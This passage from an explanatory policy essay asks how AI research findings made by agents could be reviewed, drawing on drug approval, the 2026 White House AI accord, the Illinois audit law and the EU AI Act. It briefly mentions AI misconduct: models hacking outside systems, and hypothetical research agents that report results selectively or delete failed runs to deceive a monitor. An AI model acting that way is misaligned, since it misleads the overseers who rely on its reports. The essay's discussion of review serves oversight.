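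For research that stays inside a company, the closest equivalent to selling a drug is relying on a finding. A company could require a reviewer to approve an agent's result before anyone cites it in a decision to release a model or relax a safeguard. This would let the reviewer block the use of a result, although the company could drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

### What carries over from drug approval

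The idea of an "FDA for AI" became popular in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed something like it to Congress and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency and independent audits. Carpenter and Ezell asked which conditions make approval work for drugs and whether frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, meets them. The first three columns of the table summarise their comparison, and the last applies the same conditions to a single research claim, such as "this training method reduces lying".

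| Condition | New drug | Frontier AI model | One research claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to judge | A molecule | Changes with further training or added software | The claim as the plan words it |
| Known, measurable outcomes | Death, liver damage | Many possible harms, some not yet imagined | The planned measure, if people accept it |
| Outsiders can see that testing happened | Registration, hospitals | Only for large training runs | Hardly at all |
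| Few enough companies to watch | Yes | Yes for now | Yes, but with far more claims |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are two. The first is enforcing the tests and the limits on development. The second, which they think may matter more, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks. They compare the usual safety test, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody had thought to try one.

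The second obstacle is smaller for a research claim than for a whole model. A reviewer deciding whether a model is safe must think of everything that could go wrong, but a reviewer can check whether a method reduced lying on a stated kind of question by collecting thousands of answers and calculating a confidence interval. The first obstacle is worse for a research claim, because the experiments are easy to hide.

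AI Now reaches a similar view of base models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build products. Nobody can list all their uses in advance, so it is hard to test whether they are safe and effective. How regulators treat risk to the whole financial system may be a better guide. FDA's methods fit better where an AI product has a definite use, and FDA already oversees some medical AI systems as devices.

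Two of AI Now's other lessons bear more directly on research. The first is that a regulator can make companies produce knowledge they otherwise wouldn't. Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The second is that the FDA examines both whether a drug works and whether it does harm, while AI policy has concentrated on harm. Effectiveness also matters in research on safety methods, because a company that relies on a useless method may drop a better one.

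Neither work recommends copying the FDA. AI Now takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval may not exist yet but could develop, as they did over most of a century for drugs. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge the risk of waiting, since the first severe failure might be hard to recover from.

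### Three possible reviewers

A company could set up its own review team, hire an outside auditor, or answer to a public body.

| | Team inside the laboratory | Paid outside auditor | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records it could see | Potentially everything, including abandoned runs | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Whatever the law compels the company to give |
| What it could refuse | Whatever management lets it block | To sign a favourable report | Release or sale, if the law says so |
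| How the company could capture it | Careers, shares and loyalty to colleagues | Choosing, paying and rehiring it | Fees, later jobs in industry and political pressure |

An internal team can most easily carry out the review steps described earlier, because nothing has to leave the company. But the people who want the result may also decide the team's budget and promotions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team would be harder to ignore if it reported to the board and the company had to keep the team's objections on file, as FDA does with formal dissents.

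Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised something along these lines. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use;
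2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first board review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Drug sponsors' record on follow-up studies gives reason to doubt that the companies will keep their pledges, since those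 sponsors had made their commitments to an agency with legal powers.

An outside auditor has no career inside the developer's company but wants to be hired again. Letting developers choose their auditors also creates a multiplicity problem. Suppose three firms would each independently pass a doubtful claim 40% of the time. A developer assigned one of these firms would get a pass 40% of the time, but a developer that could sound out all three and hire the most favourable would get one 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A public body could prevent this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

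Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's new Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the auditor can't stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any developer required to hire an auditor, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

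The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This requirement could make auditors and developers less candid. The law firm Cooley warns clients in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A developer that follows this advice may try to keep the most useful criticism out of the report.

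A public body could have the strongest powers to review AI research, and the European Commission comes closest to having them. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. It could therefore test for itself whether a released model lies less often than its predecessor.

American officials may get shorter access, of up to thirty days before a model's release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for this access. Thirty days is long enough to ask a model new questions, but access to the finished model alone would not reveal how many methods the developer tried before choosing one.

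### Whether the current rules reach research findings

If a developer announced that an agent had found a training method that cuts a model's lying from 40% of questions to 30%, none of these rules would clearly require anyone to check how the agent got that result.

The accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls work. They might ask whether its test for lying works, since the controls monitor alignment among other things, but the four layers don't include a review of the agent's other experiments. The Commission can examine the model once it is on the market, but the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before then. The Commission would therefore probably struggle to demand the run record behind a finding that the developer used only internally.

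In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version that predates the governor's signature, contains three provisions that could bring in research findings indirectly.

The first is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading account of the research could break this rule if the developer cited the lying result as evidence that its model would not evade human control. But the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that honestly believed an agent's selective report might not be in breach,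 unless it was unreasonable not to check.

The second concerns models that a company uses only internally, which could include research agents. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and their frameworks must cover models that get around oversight. An agent that deleted its failed runs to deceive a monitor might fall under this provision if the developer thought the behaviour could lead to a catastrophe, but ordinary selective reporting would not.

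The third is the most promising. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the auditor has to report material deviations. If the framework required a sealed plan, a complete run record and a fresh test before any agent's finding could support a risk assessment, skipping any of these would be a deviation the auditor had to report. But developers choose whether to make this commitment, and the prospect of penalties gives them a reason not to. A state that wanted research reviewed would have to require the commitment from every developer.

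### Trade secrets, scarce reviewers and delay

Developers have good reasons to guard their records. A run record can reveal training methods that were very expensive to find, and anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug on a shelf poses little risk of this kind. Under the Illinois bill, a developer may therefore require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

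Those restrictions could make a real reanalysis impossible. FDA found the two decisive placebo patients in HOPE-3 because its statisticians had the data and could rerun the analysis as they liked. As a compromise, the reviewer could bring new questions and scoring code to the developer's computers, run them there and take away only the results. The reviewer would have to trust those computers, but could test them by including some cases with known answers.

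There may also be too few qualified reviewers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for not stating the prerequisites its third-party audits depend on. For comparison, American government agencies have more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

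Reviewing research could take far fewer people if the reviewers concentrated on findings that companies use to make decisions. Suppose each of the accord's six companies relied on 20 such findings a year, and each finding took two people two weeks to check. That is 480 person-weeks of work, enough for about 11 full-time reviewers. They would need to understand both statistics and model training, and the companies they reviewed would be keen to hire them. The supply of reviewers could grow once there was steady demand, as AI Now reports happened with drug experts. Until then, a requirement to audit everything would probably lead to many superficial checks.

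The objection about delay is partly an objection to approval itself. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation. FDA's target of ten months for a novel drug would certainly be too long for a finding about a model that its developer may replace sooner. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials, not from FDA's decision, and small AI experiments are quick to repeat. Findings that depend on training a frontier model would take longer, so the reviewer should agree on the plan for those before training starts.

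Delaying a safety improvement that works can also do harm. A company could reduce this harm by letting its staff use a promising method at once if it is reversible and passes a basic check for side effects. They should keep the existing safeguards until the review is finished. If the method turns out to be useless, the company will have wasted some computing time but kept the protections it needs.
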